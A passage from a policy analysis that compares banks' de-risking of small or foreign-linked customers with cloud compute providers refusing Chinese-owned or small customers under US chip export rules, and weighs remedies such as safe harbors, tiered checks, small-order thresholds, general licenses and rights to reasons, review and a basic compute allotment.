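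The possible harm from serving the wrong customer is also much larger than a startup's loss from being wrongly refused. The Bureau of Industry and Security worries that advanced models could help a foreign military develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyber-espionage. The theft of military secrets is hard to undo, whereas a startup that is refused can often rent chips elsewhere.

Suppose that providers refuse 1,000 lawful customers, who lose $100,000 each, for a total cost of $100 million. If the refusals might prevent a disaster that would cost $50 billion, they would be worthwhile if they lowered its probability by more than 0.2 percentage points. That reduction should be measured against a provider that checks these customers properly, not one that accepts anybody, so it may be very small.

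A shared limit is a better way to deal with split accounts than refusing everyone who might be Chinese. It would stop a developer from using 63 small accounts in one data center if the operator identified the owners. It wouldn't stop the developer from renting just under 760 chips from each of six unrelated providers, but neither would a refusal policy if the developer used convincing front companies. Providers would have to share information to detect rentals split up this way.

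Refusals could also make it harder to monitor the customers that worry the government. If American and allied providers turn away every Chinese-owned company, some will rent from Huawei or Alibaba instead, and the American government will learn less about what they do. Losing that information may be acceptable if it keeps advanced chips away from a military laboratory, but it is not worth it to refuse a shop in Shenzhen that wants eight chips to translate its product descriptions.

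The case for spillover is therefore strongest for customers whose owners a provider can't identify with reasonable effort, especially customers who want hundreds of chips. It is very weak for the Chinese researcher in the Netherlands, since the provider can find out whose account it is by asking the university.

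## Rules that make a small or unfamiliar customer cheaper and safer to serve

Asking a Dutch university who is using its account might take an employee half an hour. Like a bank, a provider will do this only if R > C + p × F, where R is the revenue from the customer, C is the cost of checks, and p × F is the expected penalty. A government can't do much about R, but its rules largely determine C, p and F, and it can change them so that providers turn away fewer lawful customers.

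### Official reassurance

The cheapest safeguard is for regulators to tell companies that they don't have to refuse whole classes of customers. In 2005, FinCEN and the American bank regulators issued guidance explaining that money services businesses don't all carry the same risk. They also listed minimum checks, such as confirming that the business had registered with FinCEN and held any state license it needed. In July 2022, the agencies made the same point about all customers, writing that no customer type "presents a single level of uniform risk".

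The 2022 statement also said that it changed no legal requirements and created no new expectations for banks. C and F therefore stayed the same, and the statement could only lower a bank's estimate of p if the bank believed its next examiner would agree. But in 2019, 14 years after the first guidance, GAO still found examiners who didn't know how much checking of money transmitters to expect from banks.

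FATF's October 2014 warning against wholesale closures had no obvious effect. Eastern Europe lost correspondent banking links faster in 2017 than in 2014, though the losses might have been even worse without the warning.

Chip exporters and compute providers have had a similar experience. On May 13, 2025, Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and planned to rescind it. But the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, as the law firm Pillsbury notes, so companies had only the agency's promise for 18 months. GAO found that this promise was itself a rule covered by the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, and Commerce hadn't sent it. Morrison Foerster describes a lack of clarity in the following months about which parts of the Diffusion Rule were still valid.

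The Bureau of Industry and Security could use its published FAQ on its November 2026 rule to explain that a founder's Chinese citizenship doesn't make a company Chinese. That would help a provider that had confused the founder's nationality with the company's, but the agency can change an FAQ at any time. Putting the same sentence in the regulation would give the provider something to rely on in a dispute.

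### Simplified checks

Simplified checks lower the cost of serving a small customer. India, for example, lets people without identity documents open a "small account" with a photograph and a signature. The balance can't exceed 50,000 rupees (less than $600), and the holder can deposit no more than 100,000 rupees a year and withdraw no more than 10,000 a month. These limits replace part of the check because they make the account of little use to a launderer.

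FATF has encouraged simplified checks for low-risk customers for years. It made the risk-based approach mandatory in 2012 and published a long supplement of examples of simplified checks in 2017, according to a consultation draft (FATF, 2025). But banks are not required to use simplified checks. If an examiner later decides that a customer wasn't low-risk, a bank that did the short check is in a worse position than one that did the full check. The short check therefore lowers C, but the bank may expect it to raise p.

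On February 25, 2025, FATF (2025) revised Recommendation 1, which sets out the risk-based approach, to put more emphasis on proportionality and simplified measures. It noted that about 1.4 billion people still had no bank account, though many lack one for reasons unrelated to AML checks. FATF issued new guidance in June. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF updates guidance paper on anti-money laundering and terrorist financing measures* (2025), the tools in that guidance include digital identity systems and tiered checks, where a customer provides more information to get a less restricted account.

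The Royal Gazette, a Bermuda newspaper, reports that supervisors must now assess whether institutions are over-complying because they don't fully understand the risk. This is the most promising change because a supervisor who checks for over-compliance gives a bank some reason to worry about refusing good customers, which normally has no consequences for the bank. Countries still have to put the changes into their own rules, so it is too early to know whether banks will behave differently.

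Tiered checks would suit compute well. The student who rents one H100 for a weekend might only have to confirm a phone number and a payment card. That would cost the provider perhaps $2 of the $24 it earns from the rental, and the student's account could be limited to eight chips. A startup that wanted 64 chips would have to name its owners, and full checks could begin at several hundred. A provider can enforce these limits automatically because its software already controls how many chips each account gets.

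### Safe harbors and knowledge standards

A safe harbor lowers p by protecting a company that took specified steps, even if the customer later turns out to be a bad actor. American banks have several narrow ones. For example, they must not hold accounts for foreign shell banks, which have no physical presence anywhere, and they must keep records of who owns the foreign banks they serve. An American bank that gets a signed certification from the foreign bank at least every three years is treated as having met both duties.

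Banks retreated from correspondent banking despite this protection, probably in part because it covers only a small part of what a correspondent can get wrong. A bank with a perfect set of certifications can still pay a large fine for having an inadequate AML program or processing a payment for someone under sanctions. FinCEN's April 2026 proposal would come closer to general protection by sparing banks with sound programs from punishment for isolated mistakes.

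Export rules often also protect companies by applying only to those that know about the prohibited use. Section 744.24 works this way, as did an earlier policy on renting out chips for AI training, described in Gibson Dunn's *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors*. But a knowledge standard doesn't set a point at which a provider can stop asking questions.

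If a provider asks a startup for a list of shareholders and finds that a Hong Kong fund owns 12 percent, the provider has a warning sign it can't ignore. If the account is small, refusing it is cheaper than investigating.

A safe harbor could settle this by listing which steps are enough. The provider might have to collect a registration certificate and a signed statement naming the ultimate parent, check both names against government lists, and limit the number of chips the customer can use. If it did all this and found nothing suspicious, the government couldn't punish it if the customer had lied. The protection should end as soon as the provider learns something that contradicts the statement. Otherwise, a provider that had completed the list would have no reason to look at anything else.

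A safe harbor could determine whether a small customer is worth serving. At the prices assumed earlier, a startup that uses 64 H100s all year earns the provider a margin of about $280,000. Suppose a violation would cost the provider $87.6 million, a year's margin on 20,000 chips. If serving the startup carries a 1 in 100 chance of a violation, the expected penalty is $876,000 and the provider should refuse. A safe harbor that cut the chance to 1 in 1,000 would reduce the expected penalty to $87,600, which would make the startup worth keeping.

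The US government has already tried something similar with chip factories, which often can't tell how a chip made to someone else's design will be used. After the public asked for additional due diligence procedures, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Morrison Foerster explains that a factory must presume certain advanced chips are restricted data-center chips unless it can show otherwise in one of the ways the rule allows. Designers with "approved" or "authorized" status are easier to serve.

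This gives factories much more certainty, but it favors designers the government already knows. In November 2026 the bureau narrowed the ways other designers can overcome the presumption, depending on where they or their parent companies are based. A safe harbor for compute could also favor known customers if the easiest way to qualify were to be on an approved list.

### Checking a customer once

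If five providers share one $500 review of a startup, each pays $100. The time saved may be worth more than the money, since a startup that has passed a 31-day review could rent from a second provider the afternoon it applies.

Banks have tried sharing KYC work, with mixed results. SWIFT opened a registry in 2014 through which correspondent banks and their respondents exchange standard documents, and thousands of banks joined. But banks in Singapore shelved a shared KYC service in 2018 because it would have cost too much, and six large Nordic banks founded another, Invidem, in 2019 and later closed it.

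One obstacle is that, under FATF's standards, a bank that relies on somebody else's check remains responsible for it. The bank saves part of C but still bears all of p × F, so a cautious bank repeats the check. US rules make a limited exception when a bank relies on another federally regulated institution to identify a customer. The bank isn't responsible for that institution's mistakes if the reliance is reasonable and the institution certifies every year that it is doing the work.

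A government can also do the check itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, expanded a program for "validated end users". Several departments would review a data center operator's application to the bureau. If the operator passed, the bureau would list it in the export regulations, and suppliers could then ship it chips, up to a limit, without applying for a license each time. But the bureau called the application process "intensive", so although it suited companies buying thousands of chips, it was no use to a company renting 64.

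A smaller version might let a startup send its documents to an approved verifier and receive a certificate valid for a year. Providers that accepted the certificate would need the same protection from the verifier's mistakes that American banks have. When the startup took on a new investor, it would report the change once. The main danger is that a wrong entry could shut the startup out of every participating provider at once, so it would need a quick way to get the entry corrected.

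### General licenses

A general license permits a category of transactions that would otherwise be prohibited. Anyone who meets its conditions can use it without applying, so a provider can serve customers who clearly qualify without paying for an application or facing a penalty simply for serving them.

The US Treasury has used general licenses to keep Iranians connected to the internet. A 2014 license, D-1, allowed American companies to provide services such as email and messaging for personal communications. In September 2022 the Treasury replaced it with D-2, which added video conferencing and cloud services, among other things. The Treasury also dropped the word "personal", which directly reduced C because companies no longer had to work out whether an Iranian's communications were personal or commercial.

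Some companies restricted Iranian users despite the licenses. The 2018 study of website blocking found Iran among the most frequently blocked countries, four years after D-1. This is weak evidence, because the license didn't cover shops or banks, which may have been required to block Iranians. But GitHub restricted its Iranian users in 2019 and needed its own license to restore full service. A general license doesn't raise R, and other sanctions make it hard for Iranians to pay. A company that expects to earn almost nothing in Iran may not read the license.

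Chinese-owned startups can pay, so a general license for small amounts of computing would probably do more for them. It could allow any provider to rent up to 64 H100s to a Chinese-owned customer for civilian use, without counting them towards the limit in section 744.24. The cost of a license application would then no longer be a reason to refuse such a customer.

In a rule that took effect on July 10, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) waived export licenses for a whole group by giving the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies access to advanced computing equipment without them. But a company that needs approval first is in much the same position as one that needs a license, so the rule helps large, well-connected buyers more than unfamiliar ones.

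### Why thresholds suit compute better than banking

Exempting customers who use less than a set amount of compute lowers both C and p. The provider doesn't have to check these customers, so it can't be punished for checking them badly. It can use its billing records to see who is exempt, so it doesn't have to judge anyone's character.

Banking has few close equivalents. FATF lets banks skip identity checks on some one-off transactions below $15,000, and American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000. But these thresholds apply to transactions, so a person who opens an ordinary bank account has to identify herself even if she only ever deposits $50. This is because small sums can do great harm. A terrorist attack, for example, may cost only a few thousand dollars.

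Whether a threshold makes sense depends on what the government wants to prevent. Training one of the most powerful AI models takes thousands of chips, so a rule meant to control that training can safely ignore a customer who rents eight. But a hacker may need only one cheap server, so a rule meant to catch hackers has to cover small customers too. The bureau refused to exempt small providers from its 2024 identity proposal for this reason.

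### The small-order exception in the AI Diffusion Rule

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a license to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. To keep ordinary business going, the bureau added the Low Processing Performance exception for amounts of computing that it considered no significant risk to national security. A buyer could have received up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a license. This is equivalent to about 1,700 H100s, which would cost roughly $51 million at $30,000 each.

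The conditions were:

1. The buyer could not be in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or have its headquarters or ultimate parent there.
2. The seller had to ship directly to the buyer from abroad. The exception didn't cover sales through distributors or transfers within a country.
3. Before each sale, the buyer had to certify that the order wouldn't take it over the annual limit, counting what it had received under the exception from every seller.
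4. The seller had to send this certificate to the bureau within 30 days, and separately notify the bureau of shipments above 3.2 million TPP.
5. The buyer had to tell the bureau when it reached the limit.

A seller can't see what its competitors have sold to the same customer, so it can't add up the total. The third condition made the buyer responsible for the total and gave the bureau the records to check it. The seller had to collect one document, which made C small and predictable.

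The second condition would have excluded many of the buyers who most needed help. A university that wants 16 chips is likely to buy them from a local distributor, because a large manufacturer has little reason to take such a small order. The bureau may have considered distributors too easy to use for diversion, but the rule would have helped medium-sized buyers more than small ones.

The exception also covered only companies that bought chips, not those that rented them, so it would have helped startups mainly by making it easier for small local data centers to get chips. Another part of the rule did affect renters. Data center owners in 18 allied countries could buy chips without a license if they certified, among other things, that they wouldn't rent outsiders enough computing to train the most advanced closed models, a promise that didn't cover smaller rentals.

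The rule contained several other limits, which show how differently the bureau treated small and large buyers.

| Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 million | 200 | Shipments a seller had to report under the small-order exception |
| 26.9 million | 1,700 | One buyer's yearly total under the small-order exception |
| 253 million | 16,000 | Orders by buyers in allied countries that triggered a report |
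| 790 million | 50,000 | Ordinary licenses for one country in 2025–27, unless the bureau raised the limit |

Nobody can say how well the small-order exception worked, because Commerce gave up enforcing the rule two days before exporters had to comply with it. Commerce formally repealed the rule on November 19, 2026. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, lists the exception and the program for validated data centers among the repealed provisions. Removing the exception didn't by itself make small buyers worse off in most countries, because the worldwide license requirement that made it necessary was also removed. But the November rule introduced new license requirements for five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, where a small local buyer might have found the exception useful.

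### Splitting, outdated limits and cliffs

A customer can split a large order among several sellers, accounts or companies, or spread it over time. The Diffusion Rule dealt with splitting among sellers by counting a buyer's purchases from all of them together. It was weaker on timing, because a buyer could have received 1,700 H100s in December and another 1,700 in January. A limit on any 12-month period would have prevented this.

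Splitting among companies is harder to prevent. A rule could count all companies with the same ultimate parent as one customer, but the provider would then have to find out who owns each small customer, which is the expense the threshold was supposed to avoid. A compromise would be to have customers name their parent company when they sign up, with penalties for lying, and require the provider to verify the answer only above the threshold. The government could compare the answers across providers, as the bureau could have done with the certificates.

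Fixed limits also go out of date. The United States kept its $10,000 threshold for cash reports for half a century while prices rose more than sevenfold, so banks had to report more and more ordinary transactions. With a compute limit, faster chips push more ordinary work over the threshold, while better training methods let customers train more capable models below it. Businesses will therefore ask the government to raise the limit while security officials ask it to lower it.

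The Diffusion Rule had a schedule for some of its limits, which the bureau published in advance so that companies could plan. A validated data center company from outside the allied countries could have had up to 633 million TPP in a given country at the start of 2025, and eight times as much in 2027. The bureau set these amounts to stay about 12 months behind its forecast of the computing needed to train the largest models, and it planned to review later amounts every year.

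The same schedule wouldn't suit small customers. If the small-order limit had also grown eightfold, it would have reached 215 million TPP, or about 13,600 H100s. A limit for small customers could instead rise with the performance of the chips providers commonly rent out, so that it always covered roughly the same number of new chips. Officials would still have to check from time to time what a customer could do with that many chips.

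Finally, a threshold can make one extra chip bring a large new cost. At the assumed prices, an H100 leaves the provider about $4,380 a year. To earn back the cost of crossing the threshold within a year, the provider would need 12 extra chips in constant use if it had to spend $50,000 on a license application, or 229 if it had to build a $1 million system for checking customers. A provider just below the threshold that faced the larger cost would therefore turn away a startup that wanted 20 chips, or tell an existing customer not to add more.

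Adding duties in steps makes the increase at each threshold smaller. Under the Diffusion Rule, the seller had to notify the bureau of a shipment above about 200 H100s, but the buyer didn't need a license or validated status until it reached about 1,700. Section 744.24 has one large step at 12 million TPP. If all Chinese-owned customers share that limit, the bureau could add a lower step by not counting anyone who rents fewer than, say, eight H100s. A shop in Shenzhen could then use a few chips without taking up room under the limit that the provider would rather sell to a larger customer.

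### Whether exemptions help people evade the rules

The usual objection to these safeguards is that people with something to hide will exploit rules meant to help honest customers. The bureau had good reason to worry about this. In the Diffusion Rule, it cited reports that Chinese companies had bought restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries in countries without controls, as part of its argument for requiring licenses worldwide. Yet the same rule exempted orders of up to 1,700 H100s a year, so the bureau evidently thought tolerating some evasion at that scale was better than licensing every small order.

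Gaps can also open by accident. In a July 2026 letter to the head of the bureau (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), a senator complained that the "rescission" of the Diffusion Rule had created loopholes in other controls. One loophole affected the rule for chip factories, and press reports quoted in the letter said it might be letting an unknown number of advanced chips reach Beijing. This is a reason to keep exemptions few and simple, since officials are more likely to notice how a simple exemption interacts with other rules.

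But an exemption does harm only when a check would have stopped the evasion. Suppose a provider has 10,000 small accounts, ten of which belong to evaders, and eight of those evaders have convincing documents. A $39 identity check on every account would cost $390,000 and expose the other two. The same money would pay for 86 of the most expensive reviews in the Fenergo survey, at $4,500 each, and the provider would probably do better to spend it on customers renting hundreds of chips.

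The provider can still keep payment and usage records for every account, including exempt ones, and investigators can ask for them if they later suspect that several accounts belong to the same customer. A developer who wanted 4,000 chips at eight per account would need 500 accounts, each with a different name and means of payment, and would leave a record with each one.

These replies are much weaker when a single account can do harm. A hacker who rents one server for an afternoon doesn't need to split anything, and may have finished before anyone looks at the records. For that threat, a quick check on every account is easier to defend than a complete exemption, if the check is cheap enough that the student with one H100 is still worth serving.

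## Rights and fallback services for refused customers

Thresholds and safe harbors make a customer cheaper and safer to serve, but the provider can still say no. A government can also give refused customers a claim against the provider, such as a right to reasons or to a basic account, or it can fund a service for people whom everyone else has turned away. A claim adds a new term to the formula, A, the cost of refusing. The provider then keeps a customer if

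R + A > C + p × F

For a bank that drops a remittance shop, A has usually been close to zero.

### The right to a basic bank account

The European Union's *Directive 2014/92/EU* (2014), usually called the Payment Accounts Directive, gives everyone who lives legally in the EU a right to a basic account, including asylum seekers and people with no fixed address. The account comes with a card, transfers and cash withdrawals, either free or for a reasonable fee. A bank has ten business days to decide on a complete application. It can close the account only on certain grounds, such as deliberate illegal use or two years without a transaction. Low revenue isn't one of these grounds, so the bank can't decide whether to keep these customers just by comparing R with C.

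The directive covers only people who live in the EU and are acting outside their trade or profession, so a remittance shop or a charity has no right to an account under it. A bank must refuse anyone whose account would break AML rules. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)249* (2023) calls this the most important exception in practice. It reports that people without standard identity documents or with links to high-risk countries still have trouble opening accounts.

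France has had a right to a bank account since 1984, and it extends to companies and associations based there. A customer whom a bank has refused can apply to the Banque de France, the central bank, which picks a bank within one business day of receiving a complete file. It considers distance and each bank's market share, so no single bank has to take everyone.

Belgium has a separate right for businesses. According to FPS Economy, the Belgian economy ministry, a business first needs refusals from three banks, or two if it is also losing its existing account. A bank that doesn't answer within 15 business days counts as having refused. The Chamber of Basic Banking Services, a public body, then consults the country's financial intelligence unit and assigns the business one of the largest banks, which can charge at most 420 euros a year.

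The process takes roughly four months if three banks stay silent and everyone else uses the full time allowed: about three weeks for the refusals, 60 days for the Chamber and 45 days for the assigned bank. The assigned bank can ask for another 30 days, and time spent on its AML investigation doesn't count towards the limit. It can then still refuse on AML grounds. AWDC, which represents Antwerp's diamond traders, describes the service as many traders' only realistic way to get a Belgian account, but in late 2025 it asked the government for faster procedures and more accountability from banks.

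Britain requires its nine largest banks and building societies to offer basic accounts to eligible individuals, but businesses have no right to an account. The United States has no general right to an account, and the 2025 fair-banking order is mainly about political discrimination.

### Notice, reasons and the ban on tipping off

HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025) sets out new British rules for when a bank closes an account. The bank must give at least 90 days' notice instead of two months, explain the closure in enough detail for the customer to understand it, and mention any right to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The Treasury expects this to cost the industry £76.1 million over ten years.

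The rules cover only contracts that began on or after April 28, 2026, so somebody who opened an account in 2015 still gets the old, weaker protection. A bank that can't complete its customer checks doesn't have to give notice, and there are also exceptions where it reasonably suspects serious crime. Larger businesses can sign away the new rights in their contracts, and a bank could make that a condition of opening the account.

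Longer notice could also make closing an account slower and more expensive, which would give banks more reason to be careful about whom they accept. The new rules don't require a bank to explain why it refused to open an ordinary account.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU regulator, has tried to influence both decisions. Its *Guidelines on policies and controls for the effective management of money laundering* (2023) tell banks not to refuse entire categories of customers. Before turning anyone away, a bank should consider alternatives such as closer monitoring or limits on transfers. It should record the reason for each refusal and tell the customer where to complain. These guidelines do cover businesses. A bank that wanted to drop 40 remittance shops would have to explain in writing, for each shop, why no limit on the account would be enough. That raises A a little, though the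 bank could reuse the same explanation for all 40.

The right to reasons is weakest for customers suspected of money laundering, who most need it. A bank that has reported somebody for suspected money laundering must not tell them, because a launderer who knew could move the money or destroy evidence. The Commission found that this ban on "tipping off" often prevents banks from giving the specific reasons the directive requires. The ban can also affect customers the bank hasn't reported. If a bank explained every refusal except those involving a report, customers could infer a report from its silence, so it has a reason to tell everyone as little as possible. Belgium goes further and lets the assigned bank withhold its reasons whenever it refuses on AML grounds.

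### What the refusal figures show

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, asked 34 banks and payment companies how many customers they had turned away between July 2022 and June 2023. Its *UK Payment Accounts* (2023) gives the range for the middle half of these firms.

| Type of account | Applications refused | Accounts closed |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 0.1–6.7% | 0.2–3.4% |
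| Business | 0.2–11.4% | 1–6.9% |
| Basic | 1–35.7% | 0.4–1.8% |

Banks may refuse basic accounts on only a few grounds, yet their refusal rates varied widely. The FCA's *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024) found that much of this variation came from how banks count refusals. Some banks check for financial crime before they let anyone apply, so people who fail the check are never counted as refused applicants.

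Suppose two banks each turn away 109 of 1,000 people, 100 of them for failing the crime check. One bank runs that check before people apply, so it has 900 applicants and refuses nine, or 1 percent. The other runs it afterwards, so it has 1,000 applicants and refuses 109, or 10.9 percent.

The FCA also found that some firms gave the reason for many refusals and closures as "other", and that many firms couldn't break the figures down by business sector. The figures therefore can't show whether British banks were dropping classes of customers, although the FCA heard complaints about this from charities, pawnbrokers and adult entertainment businesses.

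The European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(2023)248* (2023) describes refusal rates for basic accounts in the EU between 2016 and 2021 as generally very low, with Latvia a clear exception, but warns that countries collected the data differently and left large gaps. The figures also leave out people who never applied, and consumer groups told the Commission that few people know about the right to a basic account.

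The French figures are more useful because they show what happens after a refusal. The Observatoire de l'inclusion bancaire (2026), a French body that monitors access to banking, reports that the Banque de France assigned a bank in 23,289 cases in 2025. Of these, 19,801 were for individuals, and banks opened 16,129 accounts for individuals under the procedure that year, or about 81 for every 100 assignments. The central bank also handled 10,000 problems that arose after an assignment, very often over identity and other customer-check documents. A right to an account therefore doesn't remove the burden of checks, and some people drop out while trying to pass them.

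Delays are common too. In a 2024 survey of people who had used the procedure, 48 percent found it hard to get the refusal letter they needed to start it. Only 48 percent of the accounts were open three weeks after the central bank chose a bank. But the accounts last, with 66 percent of those open in 2025 more than four years old.

The number of assignments has fallen by 66 percent since 2015. The Observatoire links the fall partly to new payment accounts from other companies, which people can open quickly, so it may not mean that French banks refuse fewer people. Nobody seems to have shown that any of these rights reduced refusals or closures. The British rules are too new to judge, and the Commission's figures end before the EBA issued its guidelines. But the French record shows that a right can get many refused people an account, which matters more to them than the refusal rate.

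### State-backed payment services

Governments have also tried to keep payments moving when banks withdraw. After Barclays decided to drop most of its money transfer customers, which Dahabshiil's injunction only delayed, the British government began a pilot for a "safer corridor" to Somalia. The pilot was meant to make each stage of a transfer easier to check. That could lower C and p for a bank willing to handle the payments, but it didn't oblige any bank to handle them.

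A European attempt to create a new channel did worse. In 2019 France, Germany and Britain founded INSTEX, a company meant to let European firms trade with Iran without sending money between Europe and Iran. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023. The European governments blamed Iran for obstructing it. Large European companies also had little reason to risk their American business for Iranian sales, and INSTEX couldn't protect them from US sanctions.

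The most ambitious current project is in the Pacific, where the number of correspondent relationships has fallen by 60 percent since 2011, according to the World Bank's *Safeguarding Financial Lifelines in the Pacific* (2025). The World Bank is providing $68 million in grants and loans for the project, which runs until 2030. Part of the money will pay for a fallback correspondent that a country's banks could use temporarily if they lost access to an important currency. The World Bank (2024) presents this as a stopgap until the region finds a commercial solution.

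The project became effective in April 2025, but the fallback still didn't exist at the end of that year. The Pacific Islands Forum's *CBR Project 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says four financial institutions had expressed interest and three had made the shortlist, with a contract planned for June 2026. To use the service, a local bank will have to show that it has lost a correspondent or suffered a similar event, and that it meets agreed AML standards.

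Those conditions exclude some of the banks that correspondents have dropped. A sound bank in Tuvalu that lost its correspondent because it sent too few payments could qualify, but one dropped for poor records couldn't, at least until it improved them. The project will pay to help banks do this, but help for individual banks starts only after the fallback correspondent has signed its contract. A subsidy can replace missing revenue, but a bank that looks risky to a commercial correspondent will probably look risky to a subsidized one too.

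### Public computing programs

The closest equivalents in computing are programs that give researchers and small companies free time on public machines. Governments created them to support research and industry, not to help customers whom cloud companies had refused, and their eligibility rules reflect that.

The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion on the full program over six years. The pilot was much smaller and relied partly on donations, including about $30 million in technology and support from Nvidia and $20 million in computing credits from Microsoft. At the earlier price of $2.50 per chip-hour, $50 million would pay for about 217 jobs the size of the startup's, which uses 64 H100s for 60 days. The pilot was open to researchers and teachers at American institutions,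 and to small companies only if they had a federal grant.

EuroHPC, a joint program of the EU and other European countries, has far more computing power. Its largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 advanced Nvidia chips. In 2025 EuroHPC began offering free computing time to startups and small companies for AI work, with a quick procedure for up to 5,000 chip-hours and another for up to 50,000. The startup's 92,160 chip-hours would have needed the slower procedure for large projects. Users generally have to be in the EU or a country that takes part in its research or digital programs, and the work has to be civilian.

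| Customer | NAIRR pilot | EuroHPC |
|---|---|---|
| Student at an American college | Yes, through a teacher or supervisor | No |
| Delaware startup without a federal grant | No | No |
| Chinese researcher at a Dutch university | No | Usually |
| Singapore startup with a Chinese founder | No | No |
| Small company in Haiti | No | No |

These programs therefore help some customers who are too small to be worth checking, provided they live in an eligible place. They do almost nothing for people whom providers refuse because of a link to a disfavored country, since most of those people live elsewhere. The Chinese researcher is the main exception, because eligibility for EuroHPC depends on where the university is.

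Public ownership doesn't remove the legal risk either. Section 744.24 applies to the American chips in a data center, and its basic test doesn't depend on whether a company or a government operates the center. A public center that served many Chinese-owned firms would probably have to count their use towards the same limit of 12 million TPP.

A fallback for refused customers would need different rules. It could accept anyone with written refusals from two providers, which is a lighter version of Belgium's rule for business accounts. The program could cap how much computing each customer gets, instead of restricting eligibility by where they live, and charge the market price. Most of these customers need a provider willing to sell to them rather than a subsidy, and taxpayers might reasonably object to giving foreign companies free computing.

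### A version for compute

A government that wanted to give refused compute customers similar rights could adopt five rules:

1. A provider that refuses, restricts or closes an account has to choose a reason from a short standard list and state what evidence would change its decision.
2. It has to decide within two business days on requests for up to eight H100s and within ten on larger ones. Silence counts as a refusal.
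3. The customer can ask for a review by an employee who took no part in the original decision and has the power to reverse it. The provider has five business days to complete the review.
4. Large providers publish their refusals and closures every year by country and customer size.
5. The largest providers have to offer a basic allotment of up to eight H100s, prepaid at their normal price, to anyone who passes an identity check and whom the law allows them to serve.

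The startup would get a final answer within three weeks. That is a long wait before a 60-day job, but much shorter than the four months possible in Belgium. The provider could let it use eight chips in the meantime. Britain's 90-day notice period would be longer than the whole job, so a compute rule on closures could instead let a paid job finish and give the customer time to copy its data, unless the law required the provider to stop at once.

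Compute providers could give reasons for a refusal more easily than banks can. Section 744.24 doesn't impose a general duty to report suspicious customers, so providers have no routine reports to keep secret. The reasons might include an unverified identity, an unknown owner, a missing export license, suspected misuse and a lack of chips. If investigators asked a provider to withhold details, it could give a neutral reason that it also gave many other customers, such as incomplete checks.

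A review would help most when the provider had made a mistake. If it had refused the Singapore startup because the founder is Chinese, an employee reading the file could see that the founder's nationality doesn't determine the company's status. Similarly, under the EBA's guidelines, banks' online sign-up systems shouldn't automatically reject applicants for basic accounts.

A right to a review would do much less to change a provider's decision. A half-hour review would cost about $58 in employee time, at the hourly cost behind Commerce's $39 estimate. When a student rents one H100 for a weekend, the provider makes $24 before paying for a $39 check, so it loses $15 by serving the student. Reviews would cost the provider more than that only if over a quarter of refused students asked for one. The $58 wouldn't matter to a provider that fears losing access to new chips. The basic allotment would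 have a stronger effect because the provider couldn't refuse these customers just to save money.

To avoid the FCA's problem, providers should count everyone who starts to sign up, then publish how many gave up after a request for documents, how many were refused and how many won a review. The figures would then include a student who abandons the form because he has no company registration certificate. Breaking them down by country and customer size matters because a provider might refuse 2 percent of all its customers but 40 percent of those in Kenya who spend less than $500 a month. To protect privacy, providers could combine countries with fewer than ten applicants.

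A regulator could use high refusal rates to decide which files to read, but they wouldn't prove de-risking, since fraud may be more common in some countries than in others. France has considered something similar for banks. A committee text published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, would require the head of the Banque de France to report every year on why banks close accounts.

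The allotment also has to comply with the export rule. Eight H100s come to about 126,600 TPP, so if all Chinese-owned customers share one limit, the 95th to use a full allotment would take a provider past 12 million TPP. The right could not extend to that customer or any later ones unless the Bureau of Industry and Security exempted these small accounts.

### Objections

Companies can object that they should be free to choose their customers. One *Response to consultation on effective management of ML/TF risks* argued that part of the EBA's draft would restrict managers' discretion and infringe the freedom to provide services. The FCA accepts that British firms can generally refuse customers who would be uneconomical to serve, except for basic accounts. Governments overrode this freedom for basic accounts because it is very hard to receive wages or pay rent without one. Few people need eight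 H100s as much as they need a bank account, and a refused startup can often try another provider, so the case for a guaranteed compute allotment is weaker. It would be stronger if the published figures showed that every provider was refusing the same customers. The rules on giving reasons and reviewing refusals are easier to defend, because they leave the final decision with the provider.

Explaining a refusal can also help evaders. An evader who learns that the provider couldn't identify his parent company knows what to forge next time. But an honest startup needs the same information to correct its application, and the provider can name the missing document without revealing how it detects forgeries. The fallback allotment is riskier than the explanation, because a hacker may need only one server. The provider should therefore be able to suspend an account immediately if it sees an attack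 and review the suspension afterwards.

Other customers can't use the chips a provider sets aside for basic allotments. If a large provider kept 1,000 H100s idle for this purpose, it would lose up to $21.9 million in rent a year at the earlier price. It could reduce that loss by renting them to other customers on terms that let it take them back at short notice, or by using older chips for the allotments. The government could also divide the duty among providers by market share, as the Banque de France does when it assigns banks. During a severe shortage, the allotments would still displace other customers, most likely ones who would have paid the same price and needed fewer checks.
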